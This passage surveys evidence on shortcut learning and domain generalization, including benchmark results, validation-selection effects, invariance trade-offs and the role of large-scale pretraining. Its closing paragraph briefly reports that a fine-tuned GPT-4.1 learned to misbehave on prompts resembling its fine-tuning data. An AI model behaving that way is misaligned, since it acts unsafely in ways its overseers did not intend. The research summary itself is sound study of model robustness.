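*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight other methods, including group DRO and IRM. Each dataset in its benchmark, DomainBed, comes from several sources, called domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. Each model was trained on all the domains except one and tested on that one. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the other methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%.

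This result is mostly about changed inputs, because in six of the seven datasets a new domain changes how the images look but probably not which features indicate the label. Only coloured MNIST has a shortcut whose correlation with the label changes.

*Change is Hard* covers more datasets with known shortcuts. Without group labels, last-layer retraining (DFR) had the highest average worst-group accuracy, 66.2% compared with 59.9% for ordinary training. But the whole gain came from Waterbirds, CelebA and two sets of chest X-rays, and on the other eight datasets DFR averaged 0.6 points below ordinary training.

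Ordinary training is also hard to beat in newer benchmarks. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) first tuned ordinary training carefully, then looked for methods that narrowed the gap between two groups without lowering accuracy in either. Many of the specialized methods did not reliably improve on this baseline, but a combination of random image changes consistently did. The optimizer and learning rate also clearly affected the gap.

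Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, tested models that combine video, sound, text or sensor readings. They call the gains over ordinary training marginal, but the gains varied by task. The best method gained 1 point at recognising sentiment and 8 points at diagnosing motor faults. MBCD was the best method at recognising actions in kitchen videos with sound but the worst at diagnosing motor faults.

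| | Methods | Datasets | Basis for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 9 | 7 | Three rules, compared below |
| *Change is Hard* | 20 | 12 | Worst-group accuracy, or worst-class accuracy without group labels |
| Tan and colleagues | 12 | 7 | Accuracy in each group |
| Dong and colleagues | 9 | 6 | Accuracy on held-out data from the training domains |

### Why the validation data matter

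Every method has settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty or when to stop training. People usually pick the settings that give the best accuracy on validation data. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) points out that this favours models that use the shortcut if the validation data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured the effect by choosing settings in three ways. The accuracies on coloured MNIST, in per cent and averaged over its three domains, were:

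| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM has a large lead only in the last row, where the settings depend on data that a user would not normally have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark methods. They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

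Group labels raise a similar problem, since many methods that train without them still use them for validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, selects every model in its comparison by worst-group accuracy, including those from methods that otherwise use no group labels. The next table compares the usual worst-group accuracies from earlier sections with those in *Change is Hard* when group labels were unavailable for both training and validation:

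| | Waterbirds, usual | Waterbirds, labels withheld | CelebA, usual | CelebA, labels withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 69.1 | 46.9 | 57.6 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 73.1 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 71.2 | 81.1 | 48.3 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 73.7 |

On CelebA, Just Train Twice goes from 34 points above ordinary training to 9 points below it. Group DRO falls from first place to second, and resampling the classes beats all four methods with 74.1%. The usual figures come from other papers with different training set-ups, so group labels don't explain every difference. Without group labels, group DRO and DFR also have to balance classes instead of groups.

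A better selection rule can recover much of the loss. On six datasets, choosing when to stop training by overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points, compared with choosing by worst-group accuracy. Choosing by the accuracy of the worst class lowered it by only 1.8 points. This rule needs no group labels, but it may miss failures on a very small group. If the Waterbirds validation set were as unbalanced as the training set, waterbirds on land would make up 5% of the waterbirds, and failing on all of them would lower that class's accuracy by only 5 points.

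A small reference set of trustworthy examples can also help. On Waterbirds, the method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.8% with about 60 reference examples. But its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 82.5% when 30% of the class labels in the reference set were wrong.

In practice, validation data are often as biased as the training data. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) recreated this situation with small datasets and five correction methods, and found that the validation sets contained too few minority examples to choose settings reliably. If the Waterbirds validation set had the same proportions as the training set, its 1,199 images would include only 14 waterbirds on land. At 80% accuracy, the standard error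 on 14 images is 11 percentage points, which is more than the difference between many of the methods.

The most consistent method in their study was counterfactual knowledge distillation. It changes an image just enough to alter the model's prediction, then has a teacher check whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. The teacher can be a human expert or an unbiased model, and either provides information that the other methods don't have.

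Estimating a model's accuracy from unlabelled data in the new setting would be simpler, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for doing this fail on datasets with strong spurious correlations. When its test groups differed only in the category of object, the average rank correlation between predicted and real accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.79.

### Results by kind of shift

Most of the evidence comes from tests where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) ran such tests in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, using pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. The shortcut was a coloured square, the type of background or a tint over the whole image. Training on copies showing only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. This worked best against strong correlations with the square or the background, and less well against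 the tint, which also covers the clothing.

Penalizing the model for using regions other than the clothing gained at most 1.6 points on average, even though explanations of the model's decisions then pointed more clearly to the clothing. An explanation that looks right is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the shifted test images, so even these gains are somewhat optimistic.

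Fewer studies reverse the correlation. The inverted medical tests described earlier do, as does one domain of coloured MNIST, where the colour matches the label only 10% of the time. In the usual two training domains, the colour matches 90% and 80% of the time. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added different training domains to these two. When the added domain had a 70% match, accuracy on the reversed domain remained far below accuracy on the other domains, but adding one with a 20% match nearly closed the gap.

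Simple averages may explain this. If the domains are equally large, the colour matches the label in 80% of the training images in the first case and 63% in the second. The shape matches in 75% in both cases, so it is the better cue only in the second. If a method does well after such an addition, the data may therefore be the reason.

*SpurAudio* (2026) contains a similar test for sound recognition, in which a model learns each class from one or five recordings. Accuracy fell when the background noise changed, and fell further when the noise matched that in the examples of a different class.

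Groups that never appear in training are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues compared a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background match 95% of the time with one in which they always match. Worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.4% with ordinary training. It fell from 73.1% to 58.0% with CVaR DRO, which concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, and from 79.1% to 61.5% with Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to the examples a biased model gets wrong. Both methods stayed ahead of ordinary training but lost about 15 and 18 points. SupER, which uses CLIP to locate the bird, lost only about 5 points.

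*Change is Hard* tests a broader version of this problem, with attributes such as backgrounds or subtypes that are missing from training. The table shows how balancing the data changed worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary training, depending on which part of the network learned from the balanced data:

| Main shift in the dataset | Earlier layers | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
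| Some attributes rare | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Some classes rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Some attributes missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

As with last-layer retraining, a balanced classifier can give better weights to features that the network already has, but it can't supply missing ones.

None of these comparisons trains models against one shortcut and then tests them on a different one. The closest is UrbanCars, where suppressing one shortcut often increased reliance on the other.

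Gains can disappear when the inputs within a group change, even if the groups stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which examples made up the minority group. On Waterbirds, changing the mix of species noticeably lowered worst-group accuracy for most methods. On CelebA, the accuracy of PDE, which starts training on a small balanced dataset, dropped by about 34.7%.

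Access to images from the test domain doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods that use a few of these images, without labels. On three shortcut benchmarks, most of the existing methods helped little and some did worse than ordinary training. Many of these methods try to make features from the training and test domains similar, which can align the backgrounds instead of the birds.

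The largest gap in these benchmarks is the lack of tests on new hospitals. DomainBed has no medical data, and the medical datasets in *Change is Hard* have no groups missing from training. The evidence on new hospitals comes from tests of single methods, such as *SilverLining*.

### The price of invariance

A model that does not use a shortcut loses whatever real information the shortcut carries. This loss matters little when the core feature is clear and more when it is noisy.

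Suppose a share c of X-rays show a disease clearly enough to settle the diagnosis, and the rest are unreadable. A hospital marker matches the diagnosis with probability q. One model uses only the disease and guesses on unreadable scans, while another uses the marker for those scans. If half the patients are ill, their accuracies are

$$c+\tfrac12(1-c)\qquad\text{and}\qquad c+(1-c)\,q$$

| Readable scans | Disease only | With marker, q = 90% | With marker, q = 50% | With marker, q = 10% |
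|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 96% | 80% | 64% |
| 95% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 95.5% |

With many unreadable scans, ignoring the marker lowers accuracy by 16 points in the original hospital. It doesn't improve accuracy if the marker becomes uninformative, but improves it by 16 points if the marker reverses. Unlike most real models, this one uses the marker only when the scan is unreadable. A model that let the marker override a clear scan would lose accuracy even if the marker only became uninformative.

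Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang proved in 2021 that removing a shortcut can lower accuracy even without noise, when the core features determine the label exactly. Their proof covers linear models with more parameters than training examples, where the data don't fully determine the weights. Removing the shortcut changes how the model sets the undetermined part, which can raise accuracy on some test distributions and lower it on others.

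Experiments show the same trade-off. Several of the gains that Dembinsky and colleagues found on shifted images came with lower accuracy on images where the correlation still held. In reward models, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that two existing methods of correcting for length often raised accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer but lowered it on pairs where they preferred the longer one.

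Raising worst-group accuracy can also cause more false alarms. *Change is Hard* found that models with better worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. For example, suppose 1% of patients have a disease. A model that detects 60% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy patients has a precision of 38%. A model that detects 90% of cases but wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients has a precision of 8%, even though its worst-group accuracy across sick and healthy patients is 90%, compared with 60% for the first model.

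### Does large-scale pretraining remove the problem?

More pretraining data can help. In *Change is Hard*, worst-group accuracy on images rose consistently as the pretraining data grew from the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories to 21,000, and again with SWAG, a still larger collection. But a pretrained model may already have seen images like those in the "new" domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the usual definition of domain generalization doesn't say how to treat pretrained weights.

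Large datasets also contain shortcuts that people can't see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. A model can learn to predict what an image shows from these traces. In a collection of captioned web images, for instance, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

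To test whether the correlation causes the reliance, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings and varied how often its images used that setting. As the link grew stronger, the compression setting became easier to identify from the networks' representations, as did resizing and the camera's make. Strong links also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images. They then trained image-text models on three sets of 6.4 million web images with weak, natural or strong links between camera settings and topics. The strong links made the models' predictions about content depend more on the camera.

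They tried two remedies on networks trained on ordinary ImageNet. One randomly changes the colours of training images, blurs them or turns them grey. The other adds a linear layer to the finished network and trains it adversarially to hide the JPEG setting. The last three columns show how many points accuracy changes when the traces favour the right answer instead of a wrong one:

| | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | JPEG setting identified (%, chance 17) | Effect of JPEG | Effect of resizing | Effect of camera type |
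|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 78.2 | 37.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Image changes | 77.3 | 30.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Linear layer | 77.2 | 31.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5 | 24.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The linear layer learned only from JPEG settings, but it also reduced the effects of resizing and camera type. This is the opposite of the Whac-a-Mole effect, perhaps because all these traces depend on similar fine detail in the pixels. The two remedies together lowered performance by 1.7 points in this experiment, although Stojnić and colleagues say that their remedies do not sacrifice performance.

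The image changes also raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0% and on artistic renderings from 34.5% to 37.7%. Removing camera traces may not have caused these gains, since training on grey and blurred images could help with sketches directly. The linear layer, which is a cleaner test, improved results on shifted images for many pretrained models, especially those most sensitive to the traces. But it sometimes hurt less sensitive models such as DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions.

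Vision-language models have similar weaknesses. Tan and colleagues tested versions of LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and Llama with 4 to 109 billion parameters. These models had higher average accuracy than networks trained for each task, but the differences between groups were about as large. Larger models were only slightly fairer, and architecture or training method usually mattered more than size.

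For language models, most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning. Singh's small Llama and Gemma models learned to predict sentiment from capital letters despite their pretraining, and reward models built on pretrained language models still favour longer responses. Size doesn't seem to prevent the problem, since GPT-4.1 learned to misbehave mainly on prompts that resembled its fine-tuning data. But these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the multi-method benchmarks above tests newer language models on text with a known shortcut.
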